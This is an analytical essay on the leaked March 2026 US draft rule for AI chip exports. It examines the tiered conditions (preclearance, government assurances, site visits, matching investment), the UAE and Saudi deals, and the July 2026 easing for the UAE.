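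The third reading closely resembles an older proposal. When BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023, it asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from being used together in large numbers. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Kulp, Gonzales, Smith and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, addressed this question and proposed two mechanisms. One of them, the "fixed set", would let a chip communicate at high speed only with a predetermined group of others. The paper offered this as a way to exempt chips from controls that would otherwise apply, which is the same bargain as in the March draft. No one has reported that BIS took the idea from RAND. The paper also proposed putting the limit in hardware, whereas Reuters reported a software limit, which a customer with full control of the machines has a better chance of removing.

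Nvidia's management software can already divide a rack into partitions whose GPUs cannot reach each other over NVLink, and cloud companies use this to keep their customers apart. But the operator sets the partitions and can change them. A lock the operator could not undo would need a key held by someone else, and it would have to cover the network cards as well as NVLink. No chipmaker is known to sell a GPU with such a lock. It would also complicate repairs, because when one of the 800 GPUs failed, the university would need the key-holder to admit the replacement to the set.

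Slower links did not stop DeepSeek from building its cluster with Nvidia's H800. Nvidia had designed that chip to satisfy an American rule of October 2022 that restricted chips with fast interconnects, and gave it less than half the H100's NVLink speed. A new limit could be much tighter, but training methods have also come to need less communication. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on separate groups of chips that exchanged about 500 times less data than usual, with no loss of quality. If that works as well for large models, eleven locked racks with a modest connection between them could still share one training run.

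### What the exemption was worth to a small buyer

The exemption would have spared the Lyon university an application and a wait of unknown length, but only in comparison with the draft's own licence requirement. A university in Saudi Arabia, where exporters already needed licences, could have been better off than under existing rules if the exemption applied there, though neither outlet reported that it did. If BIS had enforced the January 2025 rule, a university in a country covered by that rule could also have been better off under the exemption, because 800 GB300s exceed the rule's allowance for small buyers.

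Monitoring would have been the cheaper condition, because the tool, Fleet Intelligence, is free. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt it if it helped customers get approval. But he complained that customers who had already passed screening now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". The university would mainly have given up some privacy, since a foreign company would have held a continuous record of its equipment.

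The buyer would also have faced a legal risk. Fudan University argues that if the chips left their approved place or use, the buyer could lose the exemption and trigger General Prohibition 10, the US rule against dealing in an item once one knows of a violation involving it. A maintenance firm that learned of the breach could then refuse to service the machines for fear of penalties. A licence holder who broke its conditions would face the same risk, which comes with export controls generally, but a university is less likely than a cloud company to have staff who watch for it.

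How much the linking condition would restrict the university depends on its research. If hundreds of researchers each use a few GPUs at a time, a limit of one rack hardly matters. If the university bought the machine to train one large model, the limit would defeat that purpose, and the university would do better to apply for a licence, since no one reported a linking condition for licences.

The American government would have gained some protection against a buyer who splits a large order among several front organisations. Monitoring could show that the chips were in one place, and a working lock would make them of little use for training together. Neither monitoring nor a lock would stop a smuggler from running trained models on single racks.

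If BIS had published the rule in spring 2026, no exporter could have offered a lock that the customer was unable to remove. BIS could have accepted customers' own partitions, but the condition would then have been little more than a promise by the customer. If it had insisted on such a lock instead, every small buyer would have needed a licence until Nvidia or AMD built one.

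## From 1,000 to 200,000 chips: preclearance, government assurances and site visits

A buyer that wanted more than 1,000 chips could not have used the exemption for small purchases. According to press reports, it would have needed preclearance, and perhaps also government assurances and a site visit by US officials. For preclearance, the buyer gives the US government information about itself. Assurances are given by one government to another, so the buyer can only ask for them. For a site visit, the data centre's operator has to let the officials in.

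Any of these conditions could fail even if the others were met. A company might answer every question from BIS and still get no chips because its government refused to sign the assurances. If the company was lying, its government might still sign in good faith. An inspection relies less on what the company or government says, but it usually happens after the chips have arrived.

The press reports describe each condition in only a line or two. But BIS had already used something similar to each one by early 2026, and its earlier practice is the best available guide to what the officials probably had in mind.

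### Preclearance and the validated end user

Fudan University suggested that BIS took the idea of preclearance from its validated end user programme. Under that programme, BIS vets a foreign company once, and suppliers can then ship to it without a separate licence for each order. The link is a reasonable guess. The programme covered only China and India until October 2024, when BIS opened it to data centres in every non-embargoed country where advanced AI chips needed a licence.

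The rule that did so, printed in the Federal Register (2024), lists what an applicant had to file. Either the supplier or the data centre company could apply, and the file had to include:

- the data centre's current and potential customers, unless a law forbade naming them
- any dealings with organisations on US blacklists
- the physical security of each site, and the rules on which employees could enter it or log in
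- a cybersecurity plan, including how the company logged activity and vetted its staff
- how much computing power each intended use required
- the layout of the network, who supplied it, and how the company kept banned vendors out
- the company's training and procedures for export control

A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then reviewed the file. It looked at the company's record on US export controls, its ties to other companies, and its ability to stop customers from misusing the computing power. It also weighed the destination country's export controls and whether a government had given assurances about the chips' safe use. The committee could ask for an inspection before deciding. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations also required the applicant to agree in writing to on-site reviews by US officials.

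So the programme already combined the conditions reported for the middle tier in one procedure. That makes Fudan University's guess more plausible, and it fits the possibility that the preclearance Bloomberg reported and the assurances Reuters reported were parts of the same process.

An approved company got a letter setting out which items it could receive and on what conditions. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that BIS would also list the company and its sites by name in the regulations, and suppliers could start shipping. The chips had to stay in the approved data centres. The company could move them to another of its sites in the same country only if BIS had approved that site too, and it needed separate permission to send them abroad. Every six months it had to report its stock of chips, how it was using them, and who its customers were. BIS could suspend or revoke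 the approval at any time.

Approval as a validated end user replaced individual licences, so a company could take ten deliveries without ten applications. Under the March draft, according to Bloomberg, preclearance would have come before a licence application. BIS would therefore have kept the older programme's burdensome vetting without reducing the number of applications, unless the licence that followed covered a long series of deliveries or the questions were much lighter.

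BIS expected the 2024 rule to bring in ten applications, while the draft's condition would have applied to nearly every foreign buyer of fourteen or more full GB300 racks. BIS estimated the paperwork under the 2024 rule at 29.4 minutes per submission, but this is a standard figure for its application system and is unlikely to have included the time needed to write a cybersecurity plan.

It is uncertain how much a buyer would have had to reveal. Fudan University expected BIS to ask for the purpose of the data centre, the business model, the companies renting capacity and the architecture of the AI models. Most of these items have counterparts in the 2024 rule, which covered customers and uses, but model architecture does not. A cloud company that rents out bare machines often doesn't know the architecture of its customers' models.

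It is also unclear which company would have had to apply when one owns the chips and another uses them, as may be the case with Nscale and Microsoft. The January 2025 rule split the data centre programme into "universal" and "national" approvals. According to a government notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, applicants for national approval had to be data centre operators that owned their computing capacity. Under that model, Nscale would have applied if it owned the GPUs, but much of the information in the application would have been about Microsoft.

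### What Saudi Arabia promised

According to the document that Alper and Nellis saw, the Trump administration had already required government assurances from Saudi Arabia before the kingdom could buy advanced chips.

Those assurances most likely come from two agreements made in November 2025. On 18 November, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of understanding on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as giving the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025) similarly describes access in return for an assurance that adversaries would not use the systems. Kelley reports in *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* that the White House had no further details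 to give when asked.

The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, which covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI). The joint statement also mentions deepening "shared security commitments", according to Argaam's *Saudi Arabia, US sign strategic AI partnership* (2025).

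The memorandum is more likely to contain the Saudi assurances, because the American description of it includes the exchange that Reuters' document implies. But Riyadh may have given them in a separate letter. The public descriptions include a purpose, keeping the technology away from adversaries, but no duties. It is unclear whether the Saudi government agreed to admit inspectors, stop chips at its own borders, or report on who rents them. Reporting on renters matters because the data centres planned under the partnership would serve "local, regional and global demand", according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025). If the Saudi promise covered only the location of the chips, a foreign customer could still use them over the internet.

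The licences followed at once, on 19 November, when the Commerce Department authorised sales to Humain, a Saudi AI company, and G42, an Emirati one. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) makes clear that the limit of 35,000 chips applied to each company, so the total was 70,000. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives the amount as "the equivalent of" 35,000 GB300s. Officials were therefore counting in GB300s months before the draft leaked, which supports Bloomberg's account of the unit.

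The approvals also depended on the companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with them when it announced the decision. Humain therefore had its own obligations, in addition to whatever the Saudi government had promised. In its annual report for 2025, BIS also says the Gulf agreements have strong security conditions, but it doesn't list any.

Humain had announced a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). Its licence for 35,000 covered about 6 per cent of that total, though the chips meant for American sites needed no export licence. Approving a large plan in small steps lets Washington see how the buyer behaves before allowing more exports.

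### Which government gives the assurance

Humain is a Saudi company building in Saudi Arabia, so only one foreign government was involved. Nscale is a British company with a site at Narvik in Norway, so two would have been involved. Alper and Nellis's phrase "foreign firms" does not make clear whether Nscale would have needed the assurances from the British or the Norwegian government.

The 2024 data centre rule is also unclear about which government must give the assurances. Under one sentence in the Federal Register, the committee considers whether the "host country" has provided them. Under the next, the applicant's "national government" must approach the Commerce and State Departments to make them. For Nscale at Narvik, those would be different governments. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg took the rule to mean the government of the country where the data centre operates.

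That reading makes more practical sense. Norway controls the border that a smuggled chip would have to cross, its police can enter the building, and its courts can order the operator to keep records. Britain has more power over the company's directors and accounts, which would matter if Nscale itself were hiding a Chinese customer. A cautious official might want assurances from both governments. If BIS accepted only one, Norway's would probably be more useful, because only Norway can permit American inspections on its soil.

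Either way, the company would have depended on someone else's decision. A national champion building in its own country could expect its ministers to help, but a foreign start-up with 1,500 chips might wait a long time for a ministry to take an interest.

If a government broke its assurances, US remedies would mostly affect companies. One state cannot normally enforce a memorandum of understanding against another in court. The United States could complain, refuse further licences for that country, and revoke those it had granted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) showed in September 2025 how quickly it can withdraw an approval, when it revoked the validated end user status of several chip factories in China. Its *Annual Report to Congress* presents that step as closing a loophole that had benefited Korean- and Taiwanese-owned plants, not as a penalty for misconduct. The owners now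 need licences for equipment they used to receive without them.

None of these measures can bring back chips that have already arrived. The US has the most influence while a buyer is still waiting for deliveries, and less once all the chips are running. It would keep some influence after that through spare parts, repairs and software updates, but someone who steals chips can do without that support.

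### How BIS inspects

BIS already visits foreign buyers of controlled goods, either before shipment to check whether the buyer is genuine (a pre-licence check) or afterwards to check that the goods are where they should be (a post-shipment verification). The Commerce Department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (2026), calls both "end-use checks". The site visits in the draft were probably end-use checks under another name.

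BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, according to its annual report, but only 54 took place before shipment. It handled about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it visited the buyer beforehand in fewer than one case in 500. If preclearance had regularly involved a visit, BIS would have had to do far more pre-shipment checks.

Export control officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of the checks. Only 11 such officers were abroad as of 2025, according to Congress.wiki (2025), which summarises a House bill that would post at least 20. With some 1,620 checks among them, the 11 officers would each average about 147 a year, or roughly three per working week, often in several countries. BIS reports a "major ramp-up" of enforcement staff in 2026 but gives no new figure for officers abroad.

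Other officials do the remaining checks. Some work for the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes American exports. A GAO review concerning firearms found that neither agency had guidance on keeping these potentially conflicting duties separate.

Specialists in Washington choose whom to visit by going through shipping records, licences and intelligence reports. An officer then visits to see whether the goods are there and properly used. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes three ratings. "Favorable" closes the case. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion, and should lead to an investigation. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer did not cooperate or someone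 restricted access to the building. After an "unfavorable" or "unverified" rating, BIS is supposed to put the buyer on a watch list so that its later licence applications get closer scrutiny.

The audit found that BIS often failed to complete its checks. Of the 642 post-shipment verifications approved for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open. Nobody had made the visit in 23 of these. In most of the other 76, the visit had taken place, but the specialist in Washington had not rated the result and sent it up for approval. Half of those cases had been open for more than a year. As a result, 13 buyers with bad results were missing from the watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, who blamed weak oversight and a lack of effective quality control. One BIS supervisor partly blamed the bureau's case system, which cannot send reminders.

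Many of these failures occurred in office work in Washington, and a worldwide licensing rule would have added to that work. The inspections themselves would probably be easier in a country such as Portugal than in China, which is unusually hard to inspect. BIS agreed with the auditors' recommendations and said it was acting on them.

### What an officer can see in a data centre

Inspecting a data centre takes more work than finding one machine tool in a factory. A site with 60,000 GB300s has 834 racks. An officer can count the racks in an afternoon but can't see from the outside what they contain, and checking serial numbers against the sales records may require taking equipment out of service.

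Checking a random sample of racks saves most of that work and is likely to catch large-scale diversion, but it can miss diversion on a smaller scale. Suppose the operator has sold 42 of the 834 racks, about 5 per cent, and replaced them with look-alikes. An officer who opens 60 racks at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. If the operator has sold only eight racks, which hold 576 GPUs, the chance falls to about 45 per cent.

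Large-scale diversion seems to happen. The annual report describes a March 2026 indictment that accuses three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. If a front company has already passed its servers on, an officer who visits its address may find no servers there.

Remote use is no easier to detect in person than with an exporter's monitoring tools, because a rack looks and sounds the same whether or not the customer using it is Chinese. To identify the customer, an inspector needs contracts, payment records and access logs, and then has to find out who owns the companies named in them. No one has reported that the draft let inspectors demand such records, but under the 2024 rule US officials could review an approved company's records on site, including its customer list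 and its account of how it used the computing power.

Under international law, the officer also needs the host country's consent to carry out an inspection. An American officer in Lisbon cannot get a search warrant and has no power to force entry or demand documents. The data centre's owner can invite the officer in, but the Portuguese government can still object. This was a practical reason for BIS to want government assurances alongside visits, since a government could promise in advance to allow them.

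If the company or the government blocked a check, it would still count as unverified, and the company would face closer scrutiny the next time it applied for a licence. A buyer could therefore lose its supply of chips because of a dispute between two governments.

### A European cloud company expands

A Dutch cloud company buying 60,000 GB300s for a new data centre in Portugal, with no other chips there, would have needed no US licence in early March 2026. Under the draft, it would first have sought preclearance, probably by describing its business, security and customers. It would also have needed assurances from a government, most likely Portugal's. Nvidia or another seller could have applied for a licence only after both steps. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025. US officials might have visited the site before or after delivery.

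Two years later the company orders another 90,000 chips for the same site, bringing the total to 150,000. At the power use per chip that Nscale plans for its own sites, the data centre would grow from about 135 MW to about 340 MW, and from 834 racks to 2,084.

| Condition | First 60,000 chips | Expansion to 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Preclearance | Yes, on Bloomberg's account | A second round, or an update of the first |
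| Government assurances | Yes, on Reuters' account | Probably a new or wider promise, though the reported limit is 100,000 |
| Site visit | Possible | Possible, and probably more likely |
| Export licence | Yes | Yes, for the 90,000 new chips |

The expansion would have added few new kinds of conditions. If BIS had counted each order separately, the 90,000 chips would have fallen in the same range as the first 60,000 and been subject to the same conditions. If it had added the orders together, the total of 150,000 would have passed the 100,000 line, whose purpose is unclear. Alper and Nellis wrote that installations of up to 200,000 chips could "also" require visits. This may mean that assurances were enough up to 100,000 chips, and that visits were required as well between 100,000 and 200,000. On that reading, the expansion would have added site visits. But Bloomberg reported that any purchase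 above 1,000 chips could require visits, so the second order would at most have made a possible visit likely.

The bargaining between the company and BIS changes more. When the company places its second order, it has a running business in Portugal, customers waiting for capacity, and perhaps a half-finished building. BIS can review two years of its conduct. A bad inspection of the first 60,000 chips could hold up the next 90,000, so the company has a strong reason to keep its records in order. The second order would bring its total to 150,000 chips, close enough to the top tier at 200,000 to affect its plans for a third phase.

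If the company had put the additional chips in Norway instead, it would also have needed assurances from the Norwegian government. Under the 2024 rule, each validated end user approval covered only one country, so Portugal's assurances would not have applied to a building in Narvik. Counted by country, the company would have had 60,000 chips in one and 90,000 in the other, both below 100,000. Splitting the chips between two countries would have meant more paperwork and possibly fewer inspections.

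### Sovereignty and trade secrets

Analysts at Fudan University in China argued that such inspections would challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security. An American agency would have a say in how the owner of a data centre in Europe ran it, and the analysts compared the result to a US "enclave".

A defender of the draft could reply that a licence condition binds only those who choose to buy. No one has a right to American chips, buyers agree to the visit before they get the chips, and the host government can refuse to let the officers in. This seems right on the narrow legal point, since an inspection that both the owner and the government have accepted does not violate anyone's sovereignty.

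The reply is weaker as a description of the buyer's choice. The two main suppliers of these chips are American, so a European company that turned down the conditions would have had few good alternatives. The Dutch company could also have bought the same chips without conditions the day before the rule took effect. Its government would have had to choose between American inspectors and a smaller AI industry, and could have resented that choice even though it was free to make it.

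The objection about trade secrets is harder to answer. Fudan University said that a cloud company may get no chips unless it discloses its customers' names, and may lose those customers if it does. The reply that companies choose to buy the chips doesn't cover their customers. A Portuguese hospital that rents 40 GPUs from the Dutch company, for example, has never applied to BIS for anything, but the US government could still receive its name and a description of its computing.

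The 2024 rule partly addressed this problem by letting applicants withhold customers' names where a law forbade disclosure. A confidentiality clause in an ordinary contract might not have counted. European companies would also have had reason to worry about who would read the file, because American cloud companies compete for the same customers and the Commerce Department both polices exports and promotes American business. GAO's finding that some staff do both jobs gives that worry some basis, though it is not evidence that anyone has passed on a foreign company's secrets. BIS could have eased the concern by having its own officers read customer records on site without taking copies, but that would have added work for officers who already do about three checks a week.

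## Above 200,000 chips: the host government's role and matching investment

A company buying 60,000 chips would have needed a promise from a government, most likely the host country's. Above 200,000 chips, the host government would also have taken part in the approval. The US government would have approved exports of this size only to allied countries, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's account. The host government would have had to negotiate the deal with the US government, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*.

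Once a ministry has signed an assurance, the company can continue to deal only with BIS. If the host government takes part in the approval, the two governments have to agree on the particular project, and an unrelated dispute between them may delay a company that has full funding and a clean record.

The government of the country where the data center was located would have had to take part, whoever owned the company. If Nscale, a British firm, had wanted 250,000 chips in Norway, the Norwegian government would have had to take part on its behalf and might have had to provide money too.

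It is also unclear which countries counted as allies. BIS probably did not limit the term to countries with a mutual defence treaty, because that could have excluded the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose deal was the model for the tier. The US made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024.

### If both conditions applied, or only one

Bloomberg reported that the draft required governments both to protect the chips on their soil and to invest in the United States, while Reuters' wording suggests that either was enough. The difference matters because, if either was enough, most governments would have chosen to promise protection, which costs far less than a data centre, and the investment condition would rarely have mattered.

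Under Reuters' version, a government could have made the investment and given no security guarantees, although Alper and Nellis reported that much smaller purchases required government assurances. A buyer of 250,000 chips could then have faced a lighter security condition than a buyer of 50,000. This would not be the case if the ordinary assurances still applied above 200,000 chips and "security guarantees" meant something stronger.

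The choice may instead have belonged to Washington. Alper and Nellis wrote that officials were "considering requiring" one or the other, which could mean that the officials had not decided, or that they would decide country by country. In that case, a foreign government would not have known what it had to offer until talks began.

Bloomberg reported that the draft set no investment ratio. Accounts differ on who would have had to invest. TrendForce refers to allied nations, while Fudan University refers to the recipient of the chips. The distinction matters little in the UAE, where state funds own much of the AI industry. It matters more in Europe, where a government can't order private pension funds to invest in US data centres and would need its parliament's approval to spend public money on them.

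### The deal with the UAE

The Commerce Department said in March 2026 that it was discussing how to formalise the approach behind its Gulf agreements. The UAE's agreement is the better documented of the two.

Some of the security promises came before any demand for matching investment. In April 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, announced that Microsoft would invest $1.5 billion in G42. As part of the deal, the companies developed an assurance agreement with the US and Emirati governments on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. G42 also promised to unwind its ties with the Chinese company Huawei.

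In March 2025, the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. President Trump visited Abu Dhabi that May, and the two governments signed an AI agreement. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the agreement's central term was that the UAE would "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE.

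NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg report, gives a different account of the matching investment, in which the UAE would invest a dollar for every dollar's worth of chips it received. The United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42.

The published security terms are thinner:

- The White House said that the UAE would align its national security regulations further with American ones and protect the technology against diversion.
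- Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres, according to The National's *UAE-US AI campus announced as Trump visits Abu Dhabi* (2025).
- The two governments promised "robust US security standards" and a working group within 30 days, in U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*.

Washington also wanted to keep Chinese AI companies from using the data centres remotely. EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business news service, reported talks with Abu Dhabi and Riyadh about such a ban. One idea was "data embassies", cloud zones exempt from local data laws. Neither government has published a clause containing the ban. G42 has since begun testing a system that tracks the work on its chips and is meant to show American officials that nobody is using them illegally, which is a narrower aim than banning all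 Chinese AI companies.

The first licences took about four months. Microsoft said it had received licences in September 2025 under "stringent" safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). In October Bloomberg reported approvals for Oracle and other American companies, but none for G42. A US official said the approvals came after the UAE had made concrete plans for a reciprocal investment, and that the timing of later licences would depend partly on further plans. Washington was therefore tying the pace of exports to the investment, and the delay frustrated some Emirati officials.

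The Commerce Department first approved chips for G42 under the agreement on 19 November, in a decision that also covered Humain. G42's 35,000 chips were about a third of the 100,000 a year that Bloomberg's figures implied it would receive. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a policy memo written before the draft leaked, called the approvals a regulatory precedent. But they are a poor model for the March draft in one respect, because the UAE had to match investment for shipments far below 200,000 chips, while the draft would have required this only of the largest buyers.

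In May 2026, a year after the agreement, the Emirati ambassador said that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived.

### The easing of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, four months after withdrawing the draft, BIS let the UAE government and a list of approved companies receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) names eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, as well as G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Anyone else in the country still needs a licence but can ask to join the list, and should get a decision within 30 days.

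The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. An approved company can buy 250,000 GB300s without a licence, although BIS's separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and they will have to apply again if they have not become American companies by then.

The rule doesn't state how much buyers must invest. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) reports only that the UAE "reaffirmed" its commitment to matching investments in American AI infrastructure. BIS also gave military reasons for easing the controls, including Emirati support for a recent US operation against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also points to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy. The easing is therefore weak evidence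 that investment alone earns a country better treatment.

### A national project of 250,000 chips

If a company backed by an allied government built one data centre with 250,000 GB300s, the chips would fill 3,473 racks. The data centre would need about 560 MW at the power per chip that Nscale plans for its sites.

The chairman of Foxconn, which makes AI servers, estimated in 2026 that an AI data center would cost $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At that price, the project's 560 MW would cost about $26 billion, though this may be too high because the estimate is for the generation after the GB300. The brokerage Bernstein put the cost of a rack from the generation before the GB300 at $5.9 million, including its share of the building, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually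 cost* (2025). At that price, the project would cost about $20 billion. At Nvidia's figure of $50 to $60 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $28 to $34 billion.

The matching sum depends on the ratio and on what the government has to match. Bloomberg's account of the UAE deal refers to the value of the chips, while the White House refers to the size and power of whole data centres. Foxconn estimates that racks make up about 69 per cent of the total, or $18 billion here. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a similar share for computing hardware, $30 billion out of $44 billion. In the table, a ratio of 1 to 4 means one dollar invested in the United States for every four spent in the host country.

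| What the investor has to match | Spending at home | Match at 1 to 1 | Match at 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole data centre | $26 billion | $26 billion | $6.5 billion |
| The racks only | $18 billion | $18 billion | $4.5 billion |

If the match covered the whole project at 1 to 1, the required American investment would also have jumped from zero to about $21 billion once a data centre exceeded 200,000 chips. A government could have avoided this by splitting a 250,000-chip project equally between two companies, unless BIS treated them as one owner.

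### Whether matching doubles the cost

Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* argues that a dollar-for-dollar match would have made the chips effectively twice as expensive for foreign buyers. A 1-to-1 match would double the money needed at the start for the whole project, from $26 billion to $52 billion. But for the second $26 billion, the investor would own all or part of an American data centre, which it could rent out or sell.

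The real cost is what the investor loses by not putting the money in its best alternative. If the American data centre returns 8 per cent a year and the alternative would have returned 10, the investor gives up about $500 million a year, or 2 per cent of what it spent at home. If it later has to sell the data centre for 70 per cent of what it paid, it loses $7.8 billion, which adds 30 per cent to the cost of its home project. Such a loss is possible because much of the data centre's value is in chips that age quickly. The cost of the home project would double only if the whole American investment became worthless.

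Matching investment might cost the UAE almost nothing extra, because its companies were already buying such assets. Core42 runs a 10 MW data centre in Texas and has a 70 MW campus in New York State, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. The promotional site UAE Preferred reports that the state fund Mubadala joined a $1.4 billion investment in Crusoe, an American AI infrastructure company. If purchases like these count as matching investment, the United States would gain little that it would not have had anyway.

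It is also unclear whether the UAE's larger pledge of $1.4 trillion would count as matching investment. The pledge averages $140 billion a year, while data centres for 500,000 chips a year would cost about $53 billion by Foxconn's figure. If the pledge counts, the UAE could match every chip without committing more money.

Doubling the expense could stop a company without a rich state behind it from building at all. Its banks might lend it $26 billion but not $52 billion, even if the American data centre would be a good investment.

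### Projects that would have crossed the line

The clearest case is Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42 will build it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it with GB300 systems, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE*. At Nscale's power per chip, 1 GW would power about 430,000 to 460,000 GB300s. The first 200 MW would power about 90,000, which is below even the 100,000 line.

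The cluster is part of a planned 5 GW campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) called the largest outside the United States. The full campus could hold more than two million GB300s. In 2025 the companies were still discussing what to build after the first gigawatt, Maccioni reported for Reuters.

Whether Stargate UAE would have reached the top tier also depends on who owns its chips, because the threshold Bloomberg reported applied to the chips that one company owns in one country. G42 would have been far above the threshold if it owned them all, but if several American cloud companies owned them, each could have stayed below it.

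Humain's plan for 600,000 chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States would have exceeded the 200,000-chip threshold if Humain had put more than a third of the chips in Saudi Arabia and owned those chips itself.

### Does investment make the chips safer?

One objection to matching investment is that a data centre in Texas doesn't protect chips in Abu Dhabi. It doesn't help inspectors find missing racks or identify who is renting the others. A rich country could meet the requirement even if its customs officers were careless, while a poorer country could fail despite careful enforcement.

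The history of the UAE deal gives this objection some support. According to Bloomberg, the US at one point planned to approve about 100,000 chips a year, before the figure rose to 500,000. Despite a very large promise of investment, some officials still thought that the United States had got too little in return for the increase, especially on China, and that the security conditions lacked detail.

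A defender of the condition could reply that a country with large investments in the United States has more to lose by breaking its promises. If the UAE let chips go to China, Washington could freeze its American assets or exclude it from future deals. BIS came close to this argument in the July rule, which cites the two countries' "close military and commercial ties" and Emirati investment before describing their cooperation on protecting technology, but it did not argue that the investment deters diversion.

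The reply works best for a country like the UAE, where the state has influence over both the chips and the investments. It is weaker where a private company buys the chips and unrelated funds own the American assets, because a threat to the funds may not worry the company. It also does little about a smuggler who acts without the government's knowledge. Washington has to discover a breach before it can punish anyone, so the investment can't replace inspections.

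Large stakes also give the partner some influence. An American company that relies on Emirati money for its next data centre has a reason to lobby against freezing Emirati assets, and other foreign investors might withdraw if the US government froze them.

The amount of money the United States could freeze may also be smaller than reported. The July rule values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, but the White House had put it at $35 billion in 2023. The larger figure probably includes pledged money that has not arrived, which the United States can't freeze.

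There is a better security argument for matching by capacity, as the White House described it. If every gigawatt built in Abu Dhabi brings another gigawatt in the United States, the partner cannot gain more capacity than the United States through the deal, and more of the most powerful computing stays under American law. This would partly address the concern some US officials had about building sites as large as the UAE campus abroad. But it works only if the foreign money pays for data centres that would not otherwise be built, and a rule that counted shares in existing companies would not ensure that.

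An investment condition also makes it harder to tell why a government approved a buyer. In the July rule, BIS said it would favourably review licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. MGX had used a digital currency from a firm affiliated with President Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for Lutnick to testify about the rule and its possible security risks. The investment does not show that MGX bought its treatment, but BIS gave no separate security reason in the rule for favouring the company, so outsiders have little basis for judging the decision.

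## How the tiers compare with the rules of January 2025 and November 2026

A government can sort chip exports by destination, by the size of the purchase, or by who will use the computing power. The March draft would have sorted them mainly by purchase size. When BIS eased its controls for the UAE in July 2026, it instead went by country and a list of approved companies, and set no limit on the number of chips.

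Sorting buyers by destination is easiest to apply, because a seller knows where it is shipping, but it treats a hospital and a smuggler's front company in the same country alike. Sorting by purchase size identifies the buyers who could train a large model, though a dishonest buyer can split its orders. Sorting by user most directly addresses American officials' worry that Chinese companies and armed forces will get the computing power, but it is hardest to check, since a data centre can change its customers long after the chips arrive.

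The January 2025 rule, the March 2026 draft and the November 2026 rule all mix the three methods, in different proportions. The mix affects how each treats Nscale's planned sites at Narvik in Norway (52,000 GB300s), Loughton in England (23,000) and Sines in Portugal (12,600). Under the January 2025 rule, Nscale would have had the most trouble with Sines, the smallest site, because Portugal was not on the American list of close allies. The draft would have put all three sites in the middle tier. Under the November 2026 rule, none of them needs a licence unless it supplies a lot of computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country.

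### The January 2025 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) appeared in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but made exceptions for much of the trade. It covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and some less powerful chips with high performance for their area. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, far above that threshold.

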